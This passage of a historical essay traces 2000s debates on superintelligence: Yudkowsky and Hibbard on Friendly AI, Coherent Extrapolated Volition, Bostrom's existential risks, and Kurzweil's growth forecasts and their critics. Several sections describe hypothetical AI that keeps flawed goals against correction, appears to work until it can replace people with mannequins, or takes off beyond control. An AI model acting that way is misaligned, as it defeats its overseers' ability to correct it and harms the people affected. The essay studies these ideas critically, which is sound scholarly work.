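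A philosopher would reject the third step if they believed that anyone who truly understands a moral reason must be moved by it. The argument also shows only that a superintelligence with deadly goals is possible. How likely one is depends on how people build it, and some machines may not separate knowledge from goals as fully as this model does.

On his website Yudkowsky also argued that an AI's bad goals would last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. A mind that can change itself will likewise tend to keep its present goals, if it correctly foresees what each change will do. So an AI would probably not correct a mistake in its goals as it improved itself.

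### Bill Hibbard's objections

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought that superintelligence could be dangerous. On 9 May 2003 he posted four objections to the Institute's guidelines on the SL4 mailing list. Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that:

- **The Institute ignored politics.** Corporations would build AIs that pursue profit, and governments would build AIs that pursue power. Only a public movement and government regulation could make them protect everyone.
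- **The guidelines left their main terms undefined.** Without rigorous standards for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken", a rich organisation could interpret them to suit itself.
- **The definition of Friendliness came too late to be useful.** An AI would already have to be superintelligent to analyse most human minds and find what they share. Until then the programmers would choose its values.
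- **The theory of intelligence was too narrow.** Bayesian reasoning, which means adjusting beliefs to evidence by the rules of probability, was not enough without learning from reward and experience.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied within a day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He agreed that the theory was "confessedly incomplete" and that he could not yet specify how to teach such an AI. He said a finished theory would have to refer only to physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it can perform. He rejected the objection about learning because he thought learning from reward followed from Bayesian reasoning.

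They disagreed completely about politics. Yudkowsky did not think a greedy company could build an AI that reliably made it rich. He thought the hard part was giving an AI any chosen set of values, and that anyone who learned how to do it could just as easily give it values that represented all humanity. In his view, people who had not learned how were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". He also saw no chance of forcing anyone to build a Friendly AI against their will.

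As Hibbard forecast, large companies own the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky also assumed in his answer that anyone skilled enough to control an AI would want to use it fairly. He wrote that he found it hard to believe such a person would do something "so small and mean", but this opinion about character does not remove the risk Hibbard described.

Later that month, in the same discussion, Yudkowsky challenged supporters of regulation to name one specific, enforceable rule that would make a safe Singularity more likely (quoted in Hibbard 2003). Hibbard replied that he supported regulation because unsafe AI was highly probable without it. He later drafted a rule at the Institute's request.

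Hibbard and Yudkowsky also argued about what an AI should value. Hibbard suggested human happiness, which experts in human behaviour would train the AI to recognise in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky, quoted in Hibbard (2003), objected that "tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy faces would satisfy the same rule. He argued that such an AI would seem to work until it had the power to replace people with the mannequins, and then it would do so. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine predicts the long-term effects of its actions. He later complained that the Institute was imagining a superintelligence worse than ordinary people at telling humans from dolls.

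But the AI could tell that the mannequins were not human and still treat them the same way, if the rule it learned in training gave it no reason to care about the difference. Hibbard's proposal is safe only if the training teaches the AI to value human beings, and not just the signs of happiness it uses to recognise them.

### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

In May 2004 Yudkowsky published a new answer to the question of what a Friendly AI should do. He began with the difference between a decision and a wish. Fred wants a diamond, believes that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who hands him box A follows his decision but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky called what Fred would ask for if he knew better his volition, and proposed that the first superintelligence act on the volition of all humanity. The procedure has five parts:

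1. **Model people.** The AI builds a model of each person's mind, as detailed as the task requires.
2. **Extrapolate.** It estimates what each person would want after learning more, thinking longer, becoming more like the person they wish to be, and growing up further together with everyone else.
3. **Measure the uncertainty.** The AI notes where the result is unpredictable ("spread"), where it contradicts itself ("muddle"), and how hard it would be to explain to the person as they are now ("distance").
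4. **Look for agreement.** Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a firm preference of 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one of 60 percent.
5. **Write a successor.** The AI uses the result to work out what program humanity would want to run. This might be a different AI or none at all.

The first program is therefore meant to run only until it finds its replacement. Yudkowsky objected to every plan that gave an AI a few great moral principles, because none of their inventors had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. Human psychology, he argued, has hundreds of drives, and an AI with ten commandments would ignore the rest. He also wanted rival groups to have nothing to fight over. He imagined al-Qaeda terrorists writing a superintelligence and asked what advice he would give them if they sincerely feared making a mistake. He would tell them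 to consult everyone's considered wishes instead of their own, so he concluded that he had to do the same.

If the extrapolation turned out too chaotic, the AI would call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not", he wrote. A judge who could ask for changes would in effect be ruling the world.

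Christian Rovner, a volunteer at the Institute, worried that a majority could override someone's basic rights. Yudkowsky admitted that if 80 percent of people remained selfish even after extrapolation, they might vote to exclude the other 20 percent. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be deciding for everyone, and he expected to get at least three rights out of ten wrong. He argued that giving each person a separate AI would not solve the problem either, because someone would still have to set the rules between people, and those rules could not be revised later. A collective system could choose to become an individual one, but not the reverse. Even so, a persecuted minority would have only the Last Judge to protect it.

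Another difficulty is that a sufficiently accurate model of a person might itself be a conscious person, whom the AI would create and then delete. Yudkowsky hoped that rougher models could predict what billions of people agree on, but admitted that leaving out consciousness might bias the results.

Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, thought the proposal was an improvement but doubted that humanity's wishes would ever converge. If they didn't, the Institute's AI would shut down while other people's AIs carried on. He also thought that Google, IBM or the American military was likely to build an AI first. If the Institute did succeed, he expected the government to take over, just as he said it had suppressed an encryption device that a Wisconsin professor tried to patent in 1977.

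His last objection concerned the Institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would survive its changes to itself. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, but the Institute's statement need not be one of them. A related theorem of Gödel's, that such a system cannot prove its own consistency, is a real difficulty for an AI that must show that a successor reasoning in the same way is reliable.

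Yudkowsky ranked the question of what a Friendly AI should want below the technical problem of getting any chosen goal into a machine without killing everyone. He called the technical problem "the hard part", and the essay does not solve it. He thought the proposal so likely to distract people that he announced a price list for speculating on SL4 about its results, from $10 for 48 hours to $1,000 for a pass until the Singularity. Two days after finishing the first draft, he changed his mind about part of it and left the correction in the text.

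### Existential risk and the 2008 chapter

By then Nick Bostrom had given philosophers a way to compare AI with other dangers. In a 2002 paper for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, he defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He classified risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, whereas an existential disaster is global and terminal. He then divided existential disasters into four classes:

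- **Bangs** destroy humanity fairly suddenly, through nuclear war, for example, or a badly programmed superintelligence.
- **Crunches** leave people alive but permanently unable to develop further, perhaps because they have used up their resources.
- **Shrieks** lead to a posthuman future that realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable, such as the rule of one flawed superintelligence.
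- **Whimpers** start well, but the things that people value gradually disappear.

The definition puts extinction and a lasting bad government in the same category. That makes sense to people who care most about the whole future humanity could have had, but much less to people who care mainly about those alive now. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom also came close to Yudkowsky's view of AI, arguing that a superintelligence might become unstoppable, so its designers had to give it human-friendly motives from the start.

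Yudkowsky's *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* gave the fullest statement of the Institute's new position. It appeared in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book edited by Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft in 2006 and asked readers to replace their links to *Creating Friendly AI* with links to it.

He began by warning that people decide too early that they understand AI. Making a star out of hydrogen is difficult too, he wrote, but astronomers don't have a reputation for promising stars and failing to deliver. People misjudge AI because they use their own minds as a model for others. This works for other humans, whose brains are nearly the same, but possible minds vary far more widely. He gave the mocking name Giant Cheesecake Fallacy to the assumption that a superintelligence would do something because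 it could. A superintelligence could build enormous cheesecakes, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them. The same applies to predictions that AI will be kind or cruel by nature.

An AI doesn't need to hate people to kill them, Yudkowsky wrote, since "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". So the result depends on the builders, who could fail in two ways. They could build what they intended and find that it was a bad idea, which he called philosophical failure, or build a machine that doesn't do what they thought it would, which he called technical failure.

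Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure mainly with a story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It sorted their photographs perfectly but failed in the Army's own tests. The photographs with tanks came from cloudy days and the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. He noted that the story may not be true. He applied the lesson to Hibbard's idea of rewarding an AI for human happiness, and asked whether the galaxy would end up full of tiny smiley faces.

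Hibbard (2006) objected that he had never proposed using such a network and accused Yudkowsky of conflating two ideas. He was right about his own proposal, but the problem doesn't depend on neural networks. Whenever two rules agree on every training example, nobody can tell from the examples which rule the machine has learned.

In the draft Yudkowsky also argued that builders might get no chance to correct such a mistake. He compared an AI that improves itself with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in the reactor led on average to 1.0006 new ones, a rate at which the number grows about 400-fold over 10,000 generations. At 0.9994, it shrinks to about a four-hundredth. If each improvement to an AI sets off slightly more than one further improvement, progress could go from slow to explosive with very little change in the design. The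 reactor is an example of such a threshold in nature, but it doesn't show that AI has one.

He was no more hopeful about regulation than he had been in 2003. A plan that needs everybody to cooperate fails as soon as one person refuses, so he preferred plans that a small, determined group could carry out alone. He still wanted somebody to build a superintelligence, because a friendly one could help against every other danger the book covered.

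## 2001 to 2006: Kurzweil and the forecasts drawn from growth curves

While Yudkowsky was losing interest in the speed of computers, the inventor Ray Kurzweil based his whole forecast on it. Kurzweil, who had worked on machines that read print aloud and recognise speech, began charting the progress of electronics in the 1970s because he thought most inventions failed through bad timing. He turned the charts into a theory of history in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). The essay became the best-known case for accelerating change, the claim that technological progress speeds up along regular curves, so people can forecast it. Bloggers later counted accelerating change as one of three separate meanings of "Singularity".

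The essay first appeared as the summary of a forthcoming book, and in February 2001 J. R. Molloy copied it to the Extropians' list in case it disappeared from the web. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) kept the law and added a date for the Singularity. Kurzweil told ACM Ubiquity (2006), an online computing magazine, that the book was in its fourth printing by January 2006.

### Forty-nine machines

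Kurzweil calculated how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He plotted the results on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth makes a straight line, but his points curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

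Moore's Law covers only the last part of this chart. Kurzweil counted five technologies in succession: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off, and he argued that a new one takes over whenever the old one nears its limit. He expected integrated circuits to reach their limit by 2019 and three-dimensional molecular circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to replace them. Processors in 2026 are still silicon integrated circuits, although manufacturers now stack them and specialise them for AI.

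He fitted this formula to the machines:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

It gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2049.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to the book, Kurzweil (2005) derived this kind of growth from a few assumptions. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing speed that a dollar buys.

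1. Speed is proportional to knowledge: V = c₁W.
2. Faster computers produce new knowledge faster: dW/dt = c₂V. Together with step 1 this gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time.
3. Spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially: N = c₃e^(c₄t). New knowledge now depends on spending as well as speed, so dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.
4. The growth rate of W is therefore itself growing exponentially. The solution is W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)), which Kurzweil called double exponential growth.

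All the extra acceleration comes from step 3. If spending stopped growing, progress would fall back to an ordinary exponential. Step 2 assumes that a given amount of computing yields the same amount of new knowledge however much the engineers already know. Yudkowsky's doubling argument had the same weakness. The 2001 essay used the same assumptions but got the solution wrong. Its formula simplifies to an exponential of t², in which the growth rate rises linearly with time.

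### Curves with and without a singular point

Kurzweil's Singularity is a period of very fast change, not a point at which growth becomes infinite. An exponential doubles at equal intervals and a double exponential at shrinking ones, but both have a finite value on every date. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would "still be finite" but would look vertical to people who had not enhanced their minds.

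A hyperbolic curve does have a singular point. If a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square, dx/dt = x², then x = 1/(1 − t). It reaches 2 at t = 1/2, 4 at t = 3/4 and 8 at t = 7/8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit in before t = 1. Yudkowsky's AI engineers, who doubled their speed after two years, then one, then six months, were on such a curve.

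Exponents smaller than 2 can also produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) solved the equation for any exponent of the form (n + 1)/n and showed that x becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 1.1 postpones this to t = 10. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) had reached a similar result from a model of research in which each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a fixed number of humans add to knowledge at a steady rate, the result is Moore's Law. If computers do all the research at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed follows 1/(1 − t).

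Kurzweil gives the same equation in his appendix and remarks that even the square of W is enough to produce a singularity. He rejected the equation because "it is hard to imagine infinite knowledge" in a world of finite matter and energy, and because his data fitted the double exponential. The first reason is weaker, because a real hyperbolic process must stop short of infinity but could still go a very long way first.

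### The date in November 2026

Some Extropians took their date for the Singularity from a hyperbolic formula for human population. Munafo (2025), in *Extropianism*, gives it as population = C / (K − year), with C about 200 billion and K equal to 2027. An exponential cannot describe the same history, because if the population had always doubled every 25 years, there would have been one person on Earth around the year 1200.

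The formula goes back to the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Mora and Amiot, who published it in *Science* in November 1960. The full title of their paper, *Doomsday*, included a date, "Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", when the population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. Willms explains in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that they fitted 24 estimates of world population, from the year 0 to 1958, to the equation dN/dt = aN^(1+k), and that k came out close to 1. Von Foerster told *Time* that people's great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death", though the magazine added that he did not really believe it.

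Their fitted version is 179 billion divided by (2026.87 − year)^0.99. Both formulas are easy to check against United Nations estimates, here in billions:

| Year | C / (K − year) | Von Foerster's version | Real population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
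| 2026 | 200 | 205 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years after 1960, the world's population kept up with von Foerster's formula or ran slightly ahead of it. Umpleby published a paper in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". But the formula required the growth rate to keep rising, from about 1.5 percent a year in 1960 to 2.7 percent in 1990 and 3.7 percent in 2000. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s and then fell. Fast growth after the Second World War had put the population ahead, so the formula did not overtake it until the 1990s.

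Alexander (2019), in *1960*, attributed the failure to the mechanism behind the curve. More people produce more technology, which supports more people. This loop broke when population growth slowed, although technology kept improving. He thought AI might restart it, since money could then buy researchers directly. The formula fit two thousand years of data well, but that fit could not predict the slowdown, because nothing in the data reflected a decision to have fewer children. Kurzweil's curves could also fail unexpectedly, although they don't depend on family size.

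### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This assumes that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, and the figure changes a good deal depending on how the doubling is spread over each decade.

| How the rate rises | Progress in the 20th century | Progress in the 21st century |
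|---|---|---|
| Each decade runs at its starting rate | 10 years | 10,230 years |
| The rate rises smoothly | 14 years | 14,760 years |
| Each decade runs at its final rate | 20 years | 20,460 years |

Kurzweil's book equates the twentieth century with 20 years of progress at the rate in 2000, and the twenty-first with 20,000. He evidently applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade, which overstates the total. If the rate rises smoothly, the twenty-first century's total is a little under 15,000 years. The ratio between the two centuries is 1,024 by either method, because a hundred years contain ten doublings, so his claim of a thousandfold difference does follow from his assumption that the rate doubles every decade.

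Kurzweil also wrote that 20 more years of progress would take 14 calendar years, and the next 20 only seven. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, took this to mean that the time keeps halving, and called the result absurd. It would be absurd, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on add up to 28, which puts infinite progress in 2028. Kurzweil's wording suggested this kind of hyperbolic growth, but his model is exponential. If the rate doubles smoothly every decade, successive 20-year portions of progress take about 12.6, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times shrink more and more slowly, and their sum has no limit.

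A more serious difficulty is that progress has no unit. Kurzweil derived the rate from the time between major changes of method, which he called paradigm shifts, and someone else could choose different changes. He still reasoned from this rate. When a Nobel laureate on a panel said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away, Kurzweil agreed that they would take a hundred years of progress at the current rate, but said that this much progress would take only 25 calendar years. The smooth calculation gives 30. Kurzweil told this story in a 2001 essay, and nobody has yet built such a machine.

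### From the price of computing to 2029 and 2045

The dates in the book depend on the price of computing and an estimate of what the brain does. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from scattered pages. With the brain estimate and price dates that Kurzweil gives elsewhere, it runs as follows:

1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each, and each connection makes about 200 calculations per second. That comes to 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The book uses 10¹⁶, which Kurzweil thought enough to copy what each brain region does.
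2. By about 2023, $1,000 buys that much computing.
3. Brain scanners double their resolution every year, and working models of brain regions follow soon after the data. By the late 2020s engineers understand the brain's methods well enough to program them.
4. By 2029 a computer passes the Turing test, in which a judge holds a typed conversation and cannot tell the machine from a person.
5. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computers. Each year's new machines then match all ten billion human brains, at 10²⁶.
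6. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶, and each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil set the Singularity at 2045 for this reason.

Even a large error in the first step delays the forecast by less than a decade. Kurzweil thought that simulating every neuron in detail would take a thousand times more computing, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second, which on his formula moves the date from 2023 only to about 2031. The price forecast was too optimistic. In 2023 Nvidia's fastest graphics card for home users cost about $1,600 and did about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second at standard precision, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of what Kurzweil had forecast. Low-precision arithmetic, which is enough for much AI work, narrows the gap without closing it. His supercomputer forecast was more accurate. He expected supercomputers to match the brain by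 2010, and the fastest one passed 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2013.

The argument depends most on its third step, and Kurzweil agreed that hardware alone was not enough. AI Impacts objects that he never compared the speed of progress in brain science with that in hardware, so nothing shows that the software would be ready on time. He argued elsewhere that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the human genome, once compressed, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes. But the genome describes how to grow a brain and leaves out everything the brain learns afterwards. In 2011 the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed how quickly scientists would come to understand the brain. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and apparently had not read the book.

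The choice of 2045 is the most arbitrary part of the forecast. AI Impacts asks why machines that match all of humanity in the early 2030s would not already transform the world, and finds no reason to wait until they are a billion times more powerful. The book is also inconsistent about the date, since its appendix projects that $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second around 2049.

### Kelly's objection

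In 2006 Kevin Kelly, who had once interviewed Vinge, attacked the idea in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He pointed out that an exponential curve on a chart with a linear scale seems to shoot straight up at whatever date the chart ends. If someone redraws the chart ten years later, the part that looked vertical is nearly flat, and the curve shoots up at the new end date instead. Kelly concluded that Benjamin Franklin could have made the same chart in 1800 and announced that the Singularity was upon him.

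Kelly also used one of Kurzweil's own charts. It plots the time between major events, from the origin of life to the computer, against how long ago they happened, with both scales logarithmic. The points form a nearly straight line that stops about thirty years before the present. The journalist Kevin Drum had extended the line, which put the Singularity in 2006.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, published on 3 May, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He was right. On a logarithmic scale of years before the present, the present would be infinitely far to the right, so no line on the chart can reach today or continue into the future. Kurzweil said that a trend can be extended only when time is on a linear scale, and even then only if new technologies are available to sustain it.

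Kurzweil conceded the main point, agreeing that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the Singularity is not a single event. He said the word refers to a black hole's event horizon. Nothing is infinite there, but it is hard to see in from outside. In his view, the effect of the growth depends on the level the curve has reached. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists noticed. When it later grew from 10 million to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the growth changed everyday life.

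This reply holds for Kurzweil's dates but not for all of his language. In the book he had said that technology was reaching "the knee of the curve", but where an exponential curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the chart. His 2023 date doesn't have this problem, because the year in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second is the same however the chart is drawn. Kelly's objection also doesn't apply to a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at the same date on any scale. Von Foerster's date, which came from a hyperbola, failed because population growth slowed.

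Kelly may still have been right about how people use such dates. Munafo noticed that several methods put the Singularity around 2027 when people tried them in the late 1990s, and around 2045 when they tried them in 2014, about thirty years away each time. Kurzweil has kept to 2029 and 2045.

Kelly had a second argument that depends less on charts. To start a chain of ever smarter machines, people must be able to build a mind smarter than their own that can do the same in turn. Kelly pointed out that a chimpanzee is far smarter than an ant but cannot build anything smarter than itself, and humans may have the same limitation. Kurzweil answered that chimpanzees lack a thumb suited to making tools, whereas people had already modelled and simulated parts of the brain. Those simulations show that people can copy some of what the brain does, but not that they can improve on the whole. Kelly also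 compared the Singularity to the Rapture, when some Christians expect Jesus to take believers up to heaven, and other critics took that comparison much further.

The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, later tested a related question, whether cheap computing was about to speed up growth across the whole economy. That would happen only if information could easily replace ordinary labour, machines and materials, because otherwise the scarcer inputs would limit growth. His tests suggested that "the Singularity is not near". He wrote before the current generation of AI systems, which may have changed how much work computers can take over.

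### Vinge at Accelerating Change, and the replies in *The Futurist*

People who took such curves seriously met at the Accelerating Change conferences, which the futurist John Smart held at Stanford University from 2003 to 2005. At the last one, in September 2005, Vinge (2005) distinguished two kinds of transition. A "soft takeoff", the kind he thought Kurzweil's book described, takes years, and people may disagree about when it began. A "hard takeoff" happens very fast, perhaps in under 100 hours, and without obvious warning. Vinge was hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, which he thought might start as a side effect of an innocent experiment or as the climax of an arms race.

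Vinge also suggested why the growth curves might not lead to a Singularity. The usefulness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, so exponentially better computers would bring steady but unspectacular gains, as they did in the ratings of chess programs. He listed symptoms to watch for, such as failures of large software projects and weak demand for faster chips. He imagined a future in which programmers dig through code accumulated over thousands of years.

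He recommended intelligence amplification to make a soft takeoff more likely, because thousands of researchers already worked on it and it might let humans keep up with events. He still worried, as he had in 1993, about giving such power to minds with a violent past. He hoped to reduce the danger by keeping the research public and spreading its benefits as widely as possible.

The magazine *The Futurist* published a wider discussion of Kurzweil's forecasts in its March–April 2006 issue. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, expected advanced nanotechnology around 2025 and human-level AI in 2029. He wrote that nobody could control a superintelligence, but he did not see this as cause for alarm, because he expected people to merge with their machines and counted the resulting intelligence as human. Five people replied, including Smart. The nanotechnology writer J. Storrs Hall, in *Runaway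 Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), thought the predictions were about as good as anyone could make so far ahead. He recalled Kurzweil once telling him that, of all the reviewers of an earlier book, only Hall had called it too conservative.

Richard Eckersley, a sociologist, was more critical. Kurzweil (2006), in *Ray Kurzweil Responds to Richard Eckersley*, accused him of an "idyllic notion" of life centuries ago, when people had no antibiotics and an infectious disease could ruin a family. Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, liked the book but found that it covered the dangers of genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and defences against them, in much more detail than those of AI. On the dangers of AI, Hibbard was closer to the Institute than to Kurzweil.

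### The 2029 forecast in 2026

Kurzweil's date of 2029 falls between two recent forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of volunteers. In July 2026, its list of questions on artificial general intelligence (AGI) showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Each question had drawn at least about 1,800 forecasters, and each includes some form of Turing test among its conditions.

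Experts surveyed more formally expect to wait much longer. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median date for AGI of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel's median estimate put at 80 percent likely. The dates differ from Kurzweil's partly because the Institute asked about a system better than the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a machine could pass a Turing test without coming near that. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the same organisation, said that recent test results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

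Kurzweil has an open bet that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If that date turns out to be about right, the method will not be the one he thought most promising, which was to copy the brain with the help of tiny robots that would scan it from inside the blood vessels by 2030. His 2001 essay also mentioned a route much closer to how companies built today's language models, in which large neural networks would learn to read during the 2010s and then work through "all of the world's literature".

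## 2003 to 2009: the transhumanist and futurist blogs and the three meanings of the Singularity

Many of the people who argued over Kurzweil's forecasts did so on blogs. In the mid-2000s a small group of writers, most of them transhumanists, linked to one another's posts, quoted long passages and disagreed in the comments. They all wrote about the Singularity but meant different things by it. In September 2007 Yudkowsky sorted the meanings into three schools, and people still use his list.

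### The blogs and their writers

The main blogs had rather different readers:

- **Accelerating Future** belonged to Michael Anissimov, a science writer in San Francisco. He covered AI, nanotechnology and existential risk for people who already took them seriously. Wood (2008), in *Accelerating Future*, recommended it as "a great watering hole" for anyone who, like himself, wanted technology to improve human abilities.
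- **WorldChanging** was an environmental website that Jamais Cascio, a writer on technology and culture, co-founded in 2003, as Elon University notes. He had worked in the 1990s for a firm that wrote scenarios of the future. According to the Transhumanism Wiki, he left WorldChanging in early 2006 and moved to a blog of his own, **Open the Future**.
- **Sentient Developments** was the blog of George Dvorsky, a Canadian who had run the World Transhumanist Association's 2004 conference in Toronto.
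- **Fight Aging!** was for people who wanted medicine to defeat old age. Its author signed himself "Reason".
- **The Speculist** offered general readers optimistic commentary by Phil Bowermaster and Stephen Gordon, who also ran an internet radio show, FastForward Radio.
- **Next Big Future** carried Brian Wang's frequent short reports on research in energy, computing, nanotechnology and space travel.
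- **Futurismic** published science fiction set in the near future alongside comment on technology news.
- **The Institute's own blog** was where its staff and Yudkowsky addressed supporters.

Anissimov was the independent blogger closest to the Institute. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography *Michael Anissimov* lists him as the Institute's media director and a co-founder of its conference, the Singularity Summit. He also helped found the Immortality Institute, which opposed involuntary death, and joined a task force of the nanotechnology group behind the Responsible Nanotechnology blog. Cascio had looser ties. He spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2007 conference, and according to IEET's *Jamais Argues for an Open Source Singularity* (2007), a team from the Singularity Institute interviewed him the night before and put the video on its website. IEET is the Institute for Ethics and Emerging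 Technologies, a transhumanist think tank that James Hughes ran.

### How they argued

In April 2006 Reason announced the first Summit, to be held at Stanford University the next month. In his Fight Aging! post *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*, he praised the Institute for turning from one man's venture into a professional organisation under its director, Tyler Emerson. Emerson wrote in to correct some details, then argued with a reader called Kip.

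Kip thought the Institute's members were too confident that the Singularity would turn out well. Another commenter answered that everyone there was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Kip then asked why they were trying to hasten the Singularity, and quoted the mission on the Institute's website, "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity in order to hasten its human benefits". Emerson replied that some of the site was four or five years out of date. He said the Institute wanted to find out whether Friendly AI was possible, and would build one only if the research showed that it was. Yudkowsky had changed his mind by 2003, but in 2006 an outsider who read the website could still think the Institute was following the old plan.

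Kip also doubted that one person's help could matter. He didn't vote, because even the closest presidential elections are decided by more than one vote, and he thought a contribution to the Institute would make just as little difference. The comparison is weak if, as the website claimed, only "a tiny handful of people" were working on the problem, since one more would be noticeable. But Emerson never answered Kip's other question, which was why people shouldn't spend the effort on delaying the Singularity, even for a day, if it was likely to be a disaster.

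Other exchanges were friendlier. On 12 July 2007 Dvorsky reprinted Anissimov's list of the ten most important transhumanist technologies, which had general AI and mind uploading at the top and cryonics at the bottom. Dvorsky thought the list should include direct connections to the brain. He argued that suits that imitate touch would not be enough to make virtual reality convincing, and that it would take a device that could send signals straight to the sensory cortex.

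Later that month he attended the World Transhumanist Association's conference in Chicago, which aimed to attract the public with speakers such as Kurzweil and the actor William Shatner. Dvorsky found the number of empty seats "disturbing" (Dvorsky 2007, *Anders Sandberg wants to emulate your brain* and the posts around it). He suggested that most people didn't believe the timelines, disliked the movement's libertarian strain, or thought it reckless. Attendees included socialists, Buddhists, Mormons, anarchists and "a hefty dose of the supremely confused". The bloggers had plenty of allies, but this was the second conference in three years where Dvorsky had seen an attempt to reach outsiders fail.

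Anissimov and Reason disagreed about what people who wanted to live much longer should fund. Anissimov thought they should put work against existential risks before research on ageing. He argued that companies and patients already had strong reasons to pursue longer lives, whereas everybody expected somebody else to prevent human extinction, which he called a "loafer problem". Reason doubted that longer lives would come by themselves. In *The Singularity's Time in the Sun*, posted on Fight Aging! in June 2009, he pointed out that people had for decades been able to colonise the oceans or irrigate the Sahara but had not done so.

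He also thought that progress would not keep accelerating as long as humans ran the process. Faster computers might shorten a research project from a year to six months, but founding a company, raising money and satisfying regulators would take as long as before. A reader, Rick Schettino, told him to "be very dazzled" and calculated that on current trends solar power would supply the whole planet by 2025, sixteen years later. Solar output grew greatly, but in 2025 it met less than a tenth of the world's demand for electricity alone.

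### Cascio's open Singularity

Cascio (2004), in *Open the Future*, argued that enthusiasts and opponents of the Singularity made the same mistake of treating people as helpless. "The future doesn't just happen to us", he wrote. The enthusiasts he described believed that the universe itself was built to produce a singularity, while the opponents wanted to control or eliminate the technologies behind it.

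This was a fair objection to anyone who treated accelerating change as a law of nature. It was less fair to the Institute, whose website called the Singularity "something that we can actually go out and do". Anissimov had made Cascio's point in almost the same words, and Kurzweil used the remark to open a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. Their real disagreement was about who should do the choosing. Cascio argued for openness in four steps:

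1. Bans and tight controls don't stop a powerful technology. They move it into secret agencies, companies and sects that the public cannot supervise.
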